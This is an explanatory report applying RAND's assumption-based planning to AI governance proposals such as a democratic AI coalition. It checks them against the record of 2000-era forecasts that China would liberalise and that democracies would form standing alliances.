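# Geopolitical assumptions in AI governance proposals, and how earlier assumptions of the same kind fared

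## What is a geopolitical assumption, and how can a plan be tested for one?

A geopolitical assumption is a belief about how states will behave or relate to one another that must be true for a plan to work. Plans for making advanced AI safe contain many of them. Some plans work only if democracies act together and the United States leads them dependably. Others work only if China stays behind or accepts a deal. Western policy around 2000 rested on similar beliefs, above all that China would liberalise as it grew richer and that democracies would form standing alliances. A quarter of a century has passed since then, so the record of those beliefs is a useful check on the newer ones.

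In this report, frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI governance proposal as any proposal to gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by governing how people develop or deploy it. International order is a looser term for the rules and alliances that states keep to and the distribution of power among them.

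In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal that relies heavily on that order. It called for a global coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making machines with each other, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. The coalition would grow as staying outside it became less attractive. The first to join would be ideologically aligned democracies, which Amodei expects to be "naturally amenable to joining". He says this in a parenthesis and doesn't argue for it. His expectation depends on an unstated assumption that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, will keep sharing what it has with its allies.

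A day later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Citizens of allied nations got no exemption, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary that considered the essay alongside the order, focused on the commercial cost to a company that ties itself to national strategy. The order is also awkward for the coalition plan because, while it applied, it treated British users the same as Chinese users.

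Some decades ago, military planners worked out a way to handle questions like how much one such order should count against the plan.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. The Army had been extrapolating trends towards a single most likely future, which is reasonable in a stable world but a poor way to plan while the Soviet Union is collapsing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an organisation's existing plan and identifies the assumptions behind it. Dewar's later book of the same name (2002), written for a wider readership, keeps the same five steps and supplies some of the method's vocabulary.

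The first step is to find the plan's load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army, for example, expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and spent a great deal preparing to do so, but fighting alone would not have changed its operations. If its long-range weapons had not worked, however, the whole concept would have been in trouble. A planner finds load-bearing assumptions by looking at the choices in a plan and asking what the world must be like for each choice to be right. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, but they tend to be worth the effort. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft Army doctrine, eight of them implicit. It printed nine of the 23 as examples and thought that, of those nine, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

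The next step is to ask whether the assumption is vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make it false within the plan's lifetime. These include many events that a forecaster wouldn't expect. During the Cold War, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That could have become false because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or American voters wanted the troops home. It became false because the threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues concede would not have ranked as the most plausible cause. To get beyond current trends, they asked a group of experts to imagine waking from 30 years' sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army was now for. The questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes the experts took seriously.

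The third step is to identify signposts, which are observable events showing that a vulnerable assumption is failing or holding. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but political signposts are rarely unambiguous. In one future that RAND imagined, the United Nations took over peacekeeping from the United States. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and the team doubted that even seven in a row would be conclusive. They advised counting each intervention as a corroborating instance and weighing all such instances together against any contrary ones. The June order is likewise best read as one corroborating instance.

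The last two steps produce shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car, taking the car in for repair is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. Hedging is more work because the planner has to replan as though the assumption had already failed. RAND recommends writing out a fictional world where the assumption has failed, much as Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman do with their eight "AI worlds", which UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises.

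A hedge can wait if a signpost will give enough warning, or if the organisation can act quickly once the assumption breaks, even without warning. Otherwise it should be considered now, and this probably includes anything that takes years to build, such as a chip industry. A hedge can also do harm by helping to cause the failure it is meant to guard against. For example, an ally that builds its own AI industry in case Washington cuts it off may weaken the alliance by doing so.

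Dewar and colleagues take one of their examples from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, by way of a book by the planner Peter Schwartz. Nothing in it concerns AI, but it did turn on relations between states:

1. **Assumption.** Shell was considering a platform, at a cost of billions of dollars, to extract gas from the Troll field off Norway. The investment made sense if gas prices stayed where they had been for nearly ten years.
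2. **Vulnerability.** The Europeans had an informal agreement to leave no more than 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union. A political thaw could end the agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas.
3. **Signposts.** Shell's planners asked who would lead an economic opening in Moscow. Their names included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.
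4. **Shaping.** Shell had little hold over Soviet politics. Its shaping action served a neighbouring assumption, that oil prices would stay high: it began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell for more even if prices fell.
5. **Hedging.** Shell worked to cut the cost of the Troll project, and it declined to overpay for oil fields and rival companies while others were buying. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

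This is a success story told after the fact, so it proves little about the method. Dewar admits that nobody can directly count the surprises that planning prevented. The better evidence is that the exercise regularly turns up something the planners had missed. In 1987 it revealed that a proposed military doctrine depended on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The drafters revised the doctrine to address this. The lead then held anyway, but calling an assumption vulnerable means only that it could fail.

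Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations (2¹⁰ − 1). To keep the work manageable, Dewar and colleagues examine the ten single failures and add a combination only where someone can clearly show that it matters. This shortcut fits geopolitics badly because beliefs about states often fail together. For example, if Washington stops sharing chips with its allies, it also gives them a reason to leave an American-led coalition and to buy from China.

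The same steps can be applied to Amodei's coalition. The assumption that other democracies will join is load-bearing, because without them the plan shrinks to American export controls, meaning legal limits on selling chips, chip-making machines or AI models to named countries. It is also vulnerable, because elections change governments in both the United States and the other democracies. The benefits offered to members are shaping actions. Amodei includes a hedge in case repressive regimes never join, which is for the coalition to contain and outcompete them, but no hedge for democracies that stay out or for a United States that shuts other democracies out.

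### What American proposals take for granted

The study by Narayanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closest to applying this approach to AI policy. The researchers examined five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its approach to frontier risk, a "zero trust" framework from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI, a framework from four US senators, and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They broke each proposal into its aims, its targets, the people responsible and the tools. They then asked which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, whether the people assigned tasks can do them, and whether the tools would achieve the aims.

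The proposals overlap most in the people and procedures they require. Four of the five need a government with enough talent for technical work such as setting standards, and four need a supply of outside auditors who can examine AI systems. All five need risk-management frameworks and some way for developers, users and officials to share information. Several of these barely exist yet, so the researchers suggest that policymakers invest in them whichever proposal they favour.

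The proposals agree much less on techniques. Preventing model theft, watermarking model output, tracing harms back to AI and monitoring compute each have support from only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Four proposals, however, count on identifying and tracking risks before they become harms. Some proposals may appear to disagree only because they did not address a point, which the researchers recorded as a blank.

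None of the assumptions that Narayanan and colleagues list is about another state. They acknowledge that the five proposals lack many international perspectives, because the people who wrote them are largely based in the United States. The omission is understandable, since the proposals are mostly about domestic rules, but whether a domestic rule works can also depend on other countries. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but it could have done little about a model that someone trained and ran abroad. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in September 2026, makes this dependence explicit. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI at home and direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent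 it everywhere else.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that anyone making AI policy label assumptions as assumptions and ask whose interests they serve. Its example is a technical one, a policy that depends on AI performance continuing to improve at a steady rate. Beliefs about states should be labelled too, and five kinds of strategy depend on them most. A coalition of democracies would seek a decisive lead in AI and set terms for everyone else. Control of chips and models is meant to keep rivals behind by withholding what they need, and senators of both parties make this case for the AI OVERWATCH Act in a release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Under a US-China agreement, the two leading powers would limit AI jointly, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for one that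 could postpone superintelligence for decades. Deterrence by sabotage, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on each state's threat to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. International bodies and middle powers (states other than the United States and China with economic or diplomatic weight) might act where the great powers do not.

### How Freedom House scores countries

Several of these strategies divide the world into democracies and other countries, and the old prediction about China concerned which group it would end up in. Checking either the division or the prediction requires a measure of how free a country is. Freedom House (2026), an American research and advocacy organisation, publishes some of the best-known ratings each year.

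Analysts answer 25 questions about each country and give 0 to 4 points for each answer, for a maximum of 100. Ten questions, worth up to 40 points, concern political rights, such as whether voters chose the head of government in a free and fair election. The other 15, worth up to 60 points, concern civil liberties, such as whether the courts are independent. Analysts can also subtract up to four points from a country whose government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of its territory. In the 2026 edition, which covers events in 2025, Finland scored 100 and South Sudan 0, as L'Orient Today reported.

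Freedom House also rates each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free, based on its separate totals for political rights and civil liberties rather than its overall score out of 100. The two totals have equal weight, so a point for political rights counts for more than a point for civil liberties, and two countries with the same overall score can in principle land in different categories. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) rates the United States Free, with 32 for political rights and 49 for civil liberties, a total of 81, down from 84 the year before. Armenia is Partly Free, with 23 and 31, a total of 54, according to JAMnews' *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free' in updated Freedom House report*. The categories are wide, so a country can lose many points without changing category.

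Freedom House's figures for years around 2000 look different because its 100-point scale dates only from 2002. Until the 2020 edition, it also gave each country two ratings from 1 to 7, with 1 being the *most* free.

Freedom House's scores are judgements. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts proposed them, and staff and outside advisers debated them at review meetings, starting from the previous year's scores. Freedom House states its premise that liberal democratic societies are the best route to freedom. A reader who rejects that premise will put less weight on the rankings, though a fall of several points still usually reflects a particular event, such as a coup or a crackdown on the press. Because the questions concern conditions inside a country, a falling score is evidence of democratic backsliding (the gradual weakening of elections, courts, press or civil liberties in a democracy),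 but not direct evidence of whether that country will keep its promises to allies.

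## Did China become freer as it grew richer?

China is freer than it was under Mao Zedong, but much of that change came while the country was still poor. Between 2015 and 2025, China's Freedom House score fell from 16 to 9 out of 100 while incomes kept rising. Around 2000, many Western politicians and scholars had instead predicted regime convergence, in which authoritarian states would come to resemble liberal democracies. From the 1970s to the late 2010s, the US pursued engagement, a policy of trade and diplomatic ties with China. Scholars still dispute how far that policy depended on the belief in convergence.

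### What Clinton predicted

In early 2000 China was preparing to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for trade among its members. President Bill Clinton wanted Congress to make China's normal trading status permanent so that American firms would share in the benefits of China's membership. In a speech on 8 March, he argued that the deal would also change China from the inside (Clinton, 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*).

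Clinton described several ways this could happen. State firms had long supplied people's jobs, homes, schools and clinics, which gave the Communist Party much of its power. Foreign competition would shrink those firms, leaving the government with fewer means of control. People who did well in private business would "demand a greater say". Cheaper phones and computers would spread ideas. China had gone from 2 million internet addresses to 9 million in a year, and he joked that trying to control the internet was like nailing Jell-O to a wall.

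Clinton qualified all this more than people usually remember. He said that WTO membership "will not create a free society in China overnight" and would not guarantee that China would follow global rules or choose political reform. He expected membership to make China face that choice sooner, and to do more for freedom than American rejection would. He gave no date. He dropped his caution only occasionally, as when he said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

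Nobody can observe how China would have changed if America had turned its back on it, but the mechanisms that were expected to make China freer are easier to check. Ang (2018), a political scientist writing in Foreign Affairs, reported that China had 750 million internet users and 600 million smartphone owners but had seen no wave of political liberalisation. The state lost some of its old tools of control, as Clinton expected, but it learned to use the same technology and built new ones. According to Freedom House, censors block thousands of websites, many platforms require users to prove their identity, and the police began testing a national digital ID in July 2025.

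Clinton also cited local elections, which most of China's 900,000 villages then held. He quoted a party official in Shenyang who thought that letting the masses have a say would improve social control. Clinton predicted that the official would find "the genie of freedom" hard to put back. Villages still vote, but Freedom House reports that independent candidates often face intimidation, fraud or detention, so the official's view has proved more accurate than Clinton's.

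### Rowen's dated forecast

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor of public policy and former assistant secretary of defence, made a similar prediction and gave a date for it. He relied on modernization theory, which holds that rising income and education lead countries towards democracy or keep them democratic. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the classic version of the theory in 1959, arguing that only an educated and prosperous society could resist demagogues.

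In his 1996 article "The Short March", Rowen predicted that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. In a shorter version for the Hoover Institution, he expected China in 2015 to have an income per head of $7,000 and a freedom rating of about 33 on a scale of 0 to 100. Taiwan had scored 33 in 1984, a few years before it democratised, and South Korea had risen from 33 in 1974 to 84 in 1995. Rowen acknowledged that "China might just be different", and that there might be another crackdown or a conflict over Taiwan.

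Five years later, in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, Rowen (2001) moved the date to 2020, when he now calculated that income per head would reach $7,500. That figure is in 1998 international dollars, which adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one (purchasing power parity, or PPP). Rowen conceded that his date might seem to be slipping by one year per year, but he attributed the change to corrected arithmetic.

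His main evidence was a simple count. In 1998, 31 countries had incomes above $7,500 per head, and Freedom House rated every one of them at least Partly Free. All but Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were Free. Rowen set aside countries that owed their wealth to oil or other raw materials. He also answered three objections:

- **No strong theory connects income to freedom.** Rowen agreed, but thought the pattern strong enough without one.
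- **China's economy might disappoint.** He had assumed growth of only 4.5 per cent a year per head, against an average of 6 per cent over the previous 20 years.
- **China might not fit the pattern, having never known democracy.** People could have said the same, wrongly, of many countries that had since become democracies.

By 2007 the Chinese economy had grown faster than Rowen had assumed, and he again made a prediction for 2015. *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (Rowen 2007), published in the Journal of Democracy, predicted that China would be rated Partly Free by 2015 and Free by 2025. The numbers behind this prediction are in an earlier lecture, *中國經濟發展與自由* ("China's Economic Development and Freedom", Rowen 2007), which gives a predicted score for electoral rights every five years, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

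| Year | Rowen's predicted electoral-rights score (0–100) | Predicted category | Actual political-rights points (of 40) | Actual total (of 100) | Actual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | Partly Free | 1 | 16 | Not Free |
| 2020 | 56 | Partly Free | −2 | 9 | Not Free |
| 2025 | 70 | Free | −2 | 9 | Not Free |

The actual figures come from Freedom House (2016) for 2015, Freedom House's *China* for 2020, and the 2026 edition for 2025. The totals are negative because of the deduction for ethnic change, which in 2025 took three points off China's score for its policies in regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Without it, China would have had 1 point out of 40. On the older 1-to-7 scale, China had the worst possible rating for political rights in 2015, which converts to 0 on Rowen's scale, compared with his forecast of 40.

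Slow growth can't explain why the forecast was wrong. The American Interest's *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (2015) put income per head at $13,216 at PPP, up from $980 in 1989. Adjusted for American inflation, that is roughly $9,000 in 1998 dollars, so China had passed $7,500 at least five years before Rowen's 2001 paper expected it to. For 2024, Trading Economics' *China GDP per capita PPP* gives $23,846 in 2021 dollars, or about $17,000 in 2005 dollars.

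In his lecture, Rowen had forecast only about $12,000 by the mid-2020s, and in his article about $14,000 by 2025. An abridged reprint for students, *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (Rowen 2010), gives the $14,000 forecast for 2015 instead. This must be a misprint, because the previous lines forecast $10,000 for 2015 and the sentence itself describes growth after that year. Anyone who used the reprint to check Rowen's forecast would wrongly conclude that China's income had fallen short of it.

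One warning came before any of the forecast dates. In 1996 Rowen had expected elections to spread from villages to townships, the next level up. By 2007 they had not. He said so in his lecture, noting that the authorities had cancelled an experiment in Buyun, a township in Sichuan, and stopped two more in Shenzhen. RAND's planners would have called this a signpost, but Rowen still moved his forecast five years closer.

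### Why the money came and the freedom did not

Rowen took his 2007 scores from a model by the Harvard economist Robert Barro, who had studied more than 100 countries. In simplified form, it works like this:

*score now = a × (score five years ago) + (1 − a) × target*

The target depends on income per head, primary schooling and the gap between girls' and boys' schooling. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly institutions change. If *a* were 0.6, 13 per cent of a country's starting score would count after 20 years (0.6⁴), and the target would determine nearly all the rest. Barro found that social and economic conditions almost fully determine the level of democracy after about two decades.

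A country can therefore be much less free than its income implies and still fit the model, provided it becomes freer later. Rowen interpreted China's low score as this kind of delay. But it takes many years to tell whether a country is only delayed or won't become freer at all.

In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested whether a country grows more democratic when its own income rises, rather than whether rich countries are more democratic than poor ones. They did this by giving each country its own constant in their statistical model, to account for lasting characteristics such as colonial history or religion. With these constants included, the effect of income disappeared. They suggested that long-ago events had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy, and others on a path to neither.

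Rowen knew this argument. In his 2007 article, he quotes Acemoglu and his co-authors as finding "no evidence of a causal effect". He still concluded that growing autocracies could delay limits on their power but not prevent them.

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had offered another explanation in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), which covered 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They argued that dictatorships fall for many reasons, and that growing richer does not make a transition to democracy more likely in any simple way. Higher income does, however, help a democracy survive once it exists. Poor democracies often collapse, but none in their data had collapsed at an income above about $6,000 per head in 1985 dollars.

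A hypothetical example shows how this could produce Rowen's 31 countries. Suppose every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a democracy. Poor democracies have a 5 per cent chance each year of reverting to dictatorship, and rich ones never revert. In the long run, about 29 per cent of poor countries (2 ÷ 7) and all rich ones would be democracies. Wealth and freedom would be almost perfectly linked, even though wealth had not caused any dictatorship to democratise. A dictatorship that grew rich would still have only about a one-in-three chance of democratising within 20 years.

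By Freedom House's count, 71 per cent of the countries that were Not Free in 2005 have stayed that way. Anyone forecasting that China would leave that category needed a good reason to expect it to be an exception, and income may not have been one.

Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that growth does help create democracies, and that the effect is clearer in data from before 1950. They argued that incomes become more equal as a country develops, so the rich have less to fear from voters who might tax them and resist democracy less. This explanation is plausible for nineteenth-century Europe but fits China poorly, since Rowen himself reported that inequality there was rising.

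Another possibility is that Rowen misjudged what his own model implied. *The Longest March* (Chin 2018) replicated the model and found that it gave no democracy in China before 2030–35. Chin used data from 140 countries from 1950 to 2015, in five-year steps, according to *Is Democracy in China's Future*, a 2017 column in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times. Strictly speaking, the model has not yet failed. But the new date is for full democracy, which is a higher bar than Partly Free, and China has moved away from both. Chin did not treat the date as a prediction. He thought democratization would take a very long time because the regime had popular support and no major social group was pressing for democracy.

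In *China: Totalitarianism's Long Shadow* (2021), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that a regime with a totalitarian past is far harder to democratise than an ordinary authoritarian one because it is much better able to counteract the liberalising effects of growth. If he's right, South Korea was a poor guide to China. Taiwan fits his argument less well, since its ruling party had also organised itself on Leninist lines, though it never controlled society as thoroughly as Mao did.

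Rowen's lecture gives an example of this capacity. Citizens could criticise the government online every day, he wrote, and the authorities would pay little attention, but they would crack down if even three or four people began to organise. Rowen treated the tolerance of criticism as progress. It also let the party allow a modern economy, and the flow of information it needs, while preventing the organised opposition that could have threatened the party.

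### Who expected something else?

Several writers were sceptical at the time. Pei himself warned in *Future Shock* (2001) that WTO membership would put new strains on China's political system. In *The China Fantasy* (2007), the journalist James Mann complained that Americans discussed only two futures for China, a soothing one in which trade brought democracy and a violent one in which the system collapsed. He described a third, in which China would grow rich and powerful but remain a one-party state. The same year, the Israeli historian Azar Gat argued in *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* that capitalist dictatorships were economically viable. He thought that Germany and Japan had lost the Second World War largely because they were smaller than the United States and its allies, and that China would not have that weakness.

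Mann and Gat look prescient, but not everyone who was pessimistic about Western hopes was right. Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China, predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) that the regime would fall within ten years. In December 2011, with the party still in power, Chang moved the date to 2012. A 2015 essay in The American Interest said the party had "repeatedly defied doomsayers", though the essay's title described the party as in its twilight.

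Some of the optimists also kept their view. Bruce Gilley had forecast in 2004 that a democratic transition would come around 2020, and no later than 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed. In *Why China Is Ripe for a Democratic Transition*, Gilley (2019) stood by this forecast and argued that China's leaders were trying to run an upper-middle-income economy with a poor country's political system.

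The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this kind of forecasting for about 20 years. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. When they were wrong, they rarely changed their minds much, and they often said they had been wrong only about the timing.

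Rowen, Chang and Gilley all fit this description to some degree. But Tetlock's results are also a reason not to give Mann and Gat too much credit. With enough people making predictions about China, some were bound to be right, and one correct prediction doesn't show whether a forecaster had insight or luck. Tetlock could compare people only because each had answered many questions and given probabilities for the answers. Rowen gave none, so it's impossible to say how surprised he should have been by the outcome.

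A rough calculation shows how much China's case should change someone's mind. Someone in 2005 might have thought modernization theory equally likely to be right or wrong, and given China an 80 per cent chance of liberalising within 20 years if it was right and a 33 per cent chance if it was wrong, as in the example above. After 20 years without liberalisation, this person should give the theory a probability of about 23 per cent. That is well below 50 per cent but also well above zero, and the size of the drop depends on how confident the theory's supporters were in the first place.

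The same applies to plans for AI. The coalition Amodei proposes depends on a weaker form of the old hope, that countries outside it will find joining on the members' terms more and more attractive. The record gives reason to doubt that China will. It is much weaker evidence that China will still be a one-party state in 2045, and a strategy that depended on this would repeat Rowen's mistake in the other direction.

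### Did American policy depend on the prediction?

In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had served under President Obama and would later serve under President Biden, published *The China Reckoning* in Foreign Affairs. They argued that American policymakers of all persuasions had overestimated their power to shape China. They wrote that neither trade nor diplomacy had opened China's politics or economy as policymakers expected, and that military power had not led China to accept American leadership in Asia. The article helped make it conventional wisdom in Washington that engagement had failed.

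Two replies in 2019 questioned whether engagement had ever had the goals that Campbell and Ratner attributed to it. In *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that critics had exaggerated how much engagement was meant to democratise China. He wrote that American governments had mainly wanted China to join international institutions and cooperate on problems such as the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the record on those goals was mixed rather than bad. In *Matters of Record*, Neil Thomas reviewed what presidents and officials had said since the 1970s and found that they often hoped for a freer China but justified their policy mostly by security and economic interests.

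Dewar distinguishes important assumptions from load-bearing ones. Many officials believed China would liberalise, but that belief was load-bearing only if they would have acted differently without it.

Clinton's speech partly supports Johnston and Thomas. He called the trade deal "the equivalent of a one-way street", because China had to open its markets while the United States only had to keep its own as open as before. He said that Congress's vote would not decide whether China joined the WTO, and that European and Asian firms would take the business if Americans stayed out. He also warned that a weak and chaotic China could be as dangerous as a strong one. None of these arguments depends on China becoming a democracy, so Clinton would probably have wanted the deal even if he had not expected it to make China more democratic.

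It is less clear whether the bill would have passed without the prediction. Clinton spent much of the speech answering people who thought the United States should not reward a government that jailed its critics, and he answered them by promising a freer China. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2000 by 237 votes to 197, so it would have failed if 20 supporters had voted the other way. It seems quite possible that Clinton would have wanted the bill without the prediction but needed the prediction to win a majority.

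Some advocates of engagement clearly depended on the assumption that China would become freer as it grew richer. Rowen wrote in 1996 that Washington should stop tying trade to political disputes because a richer China would become more democratic. He described a tacit deal in which Beijing bets on the benefits of wealth, Taiwan holds off declaring independence, and Washington "bets that a rich China will become democratic". He thought this would eventually allow a peaceful settlement over Taiwan. As a hedge, he proposed selling Taiwan more advanced weapons and making clear that the United States would defend it against attack. The hedge was sensible even on his own forecast, because he expected China to grow militarily stronger before it grew more democratic.

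Campbell and Ratner are therefore right about the belief, and Johnston and Thomas are probably right that much of the policy could have been justified without it. This matters for later plans because governments do not always need to be similar to cooperate. Regimes that disliked and distrusted each other have signed agreements before, and a failed prediction about China's politics does not show whether China would keep a deal.

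### Russia and the wider trend

Western governments also had high hopes for Russia in this period. They admitted it to the Group of Eight in the late 1990s, and it joined the WTO in 2012. In 2014 it annexed Crimea, and the Group suspended it. Russia scored 12 out of 100 for 2025, three points more than China.

Russia already appeared to contradict Rowen's rule in 2007. Its income per head was $11,900 at PPP, well above his threshold, and Freedom House had recently downgraded it from Partly Free to Not Free. In a note to his lecture, he counted it among the oil-rich countries, which his rule excluded, because oil and gas brought in more than 60 per cent of its export revenue. In the same note he discussed Thailand, which had also passed the threshold and had just had a military coup, and he called coups rare. According to Freedom House, Thailand has had more than 20 coups or attempted coups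 since the 1930s, and it had another in 2014. It is reasonable to treat oil states separately, since their rulers can live off the oil and need less from taxpayers, but two exceptions should still have lowered his confidence in the rule.

Worldwide trends have not matched the optimism of 2000 either. In 2025 freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35, the 20th year in a row with more declines than gains. Freedom House says this disproves predictions from the early 2000s of global momentum towards liberalisation. The best evidence is the record of the 59 countries that Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) counts as Partly Free in 2005. Since then, 19 of them have fallen to Not Free and only 9 have risen to Free. These countries already had some working democratic institutions, so convergence should have been easiest there.

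The share of the world's people living in Free countries fell from 46 per cent to 21 per cent over the two decades, mostly because Freedom House moved India, home to between a sixth and a fifth of humanity, from Free to Partly Free in its ratings for 2020. The share of countries rated Free barely changed, falling from 46 per cent to 45 per cent.

Established democracies mostly lasted, as Przeworski and Limongi would have expected. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free every year since. But wealth did not fully protect freedom. Hungary, an EU member, fell from 93 points to 65 and became Partly Free, and the United States lost 12 points while remaining Free. Przeworski and Limongi had asked only whether democracies collapse, and a country can lose a great deal of freedom before its democracy collapses.

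A forecaster in 2005 who predicted that every country would keep its current rating would have been right about 87 per cent of the Free countries and 71 per cent of the Not Free ones. Tetlock's experts would have struggled to match that accuracy. The same prediction would also have been more accurate about China than any of Rowen's three forecasts. This stability was good news for anyone who hoped to unite the world's democracies, since nearly all the likely members of such an alliance in 2005 were still eligible 20 years later.

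## Did democracies form the alliances proposed for them after 2000?

Democracies formed few of the alliances proposed for them. Between 2000 and 2021, politicians and scholars proposed several new groupings of democracies, some with the power to authorise wars. Only the Community of Democracies and the Summits for Democracy were created, and neither could require anything of its members. Older alliances did better. NATO, the military alliance of North America and Europe, grew from 19 members to 32, and in 2022 most rich democracies imposed sanctions on Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine. Fear of Russia explains NATO's growth and the sanctions better than a shared form of government does.

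### The Community of Democracies

Some Americans had wanted an organisation for democracies since the Cold War. *Toward a community of democracies* describes one group's attempt to interest Ronald Reagan's administration in the idea. The Clinton administration started such an organisation in June 2000, when Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, and Bronisław Geremek, Poland's foreign minister, brought ministers from more than 100 countries to Warsaw to endorse a declaration of democratic principles. RFE/RL (2000) reported that only the ministers of France and Honduras declined to sign.

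The founders of the Community of Democracies invited some governments with doubtful democratic records. They hoped to encourage these governments and to make it embarrassing for them to break principles they had endorsed in public. The *Warsaw Declaration* (2000) names Algeria, Azerbaijan and Egypt among the participants, though none of the three held free elections. The political scientist James Fearon (2009), in *An International Organization for Democracies?*, describes how a small group of governments kept control of the invitations. In 2007 that group invited Iraq and Afghanistan against the advice of its own panel of experts.

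The Community of Democracies still exists, and the tools it lists are mainly dialogue, advocacy and training (Community of Democracies, 2024). Fearon thought the Community had little future as a body that met occasionally to praise democracy. He wanted it to become something like a credit-rating agency, with independent experts judging whether each member was still a democracy. He thought it should do nothing else, because democracies rarely hold a common view on world affairs. Its members did not adopt the idea.

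### A concert that could authorise war

A smaller and much stronger body was the aim of Ikenberry and Slaughter (2006), in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*. It was the final report of the Princeton Project, a study of American security policy with nearly 400 contributors from both parties. Their Concert of Democracies would bring together America's allies in Europe and Asia with India, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico. A country would join by accepting four obligations:

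- never to use force, or plan to use it, against another member;
- to hold regular, free, multiparty elections;
- to guarantee civil and political rights through independent courts;
- to accept that other states may step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities.

The Concert would have gained its greatest power only if the UN Security Council was still unreformed by 2010. A supermajority of the Concert's members could then have approved the use of force, and no member would have had a veto. The Council remained unreformed, but the Concert was never created.

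Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, who had both served on Clinton's National Security Council staff, described the Concert in detail in *Democracies of the World Unite* (The American Interest, 2007). They thought that about 60 countries would qualify. The Concert would have a permanent secretariat, a budget and regular summits. Its members would begin by agreeing common positions at the UN, and Washington would try to win over Brazil, Germany, India and Japan early on. In time, members would train their forces together, share intelligence and abolish tariffs on each other's goods, which would give other countries a reason to become democracies.

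Senator John McCain took the idea into his presidential campaign. In *Address at the Hoover Institution on U.S. Foreign Policy*, McCain (2007) described a League of Democracies that would act where the UN had failed, as in Darfur, and impose sanctions on Iran. Its members would also open their markets to one another. McCain promised to call a summit of democracies in his first year as president. He later said that more than 100 nations would be eligible, according to CBS News' *John McCain's Democratic Realism*.

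In October 2007 McCain wanted a league with military power, but by April 2008 he was describing an informal coalition with changing members and no military role. The Los Angeles Times' *McCain eases proposal for alternative to U.N* (2008) quoted a British official who said the league "doesn't fit in our plans". Other Europeans suspected that its real purpose was to bypass the UN, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer said on television that this was exactly why he liked it.

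McCain lost the election. Barack Obama gave Slaughter and Daalder senior posts, but Fearon observed in 2009 that the new administration would not pursue the league. The league had supporters in both parties and in government, but no president who wanted it and no foreign governments willing to join.

### The case for a league, and the case against

Daalder and Lindsay acknowledged that democracies quarrel, but argued that they are better at settling their quarrels because governments bound by law and answerable to voters can trust each other's word, as they cannot fully trust China's or Russia's. NATO was their main evidence. They also pointed out that the 20 largest democracies accounted for three-quarters of the world's military spending, so a united group could act effectively. And they expected membership to change how countries saw themselves, so that Brazil or India would begin to define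 its interests as a democracy.

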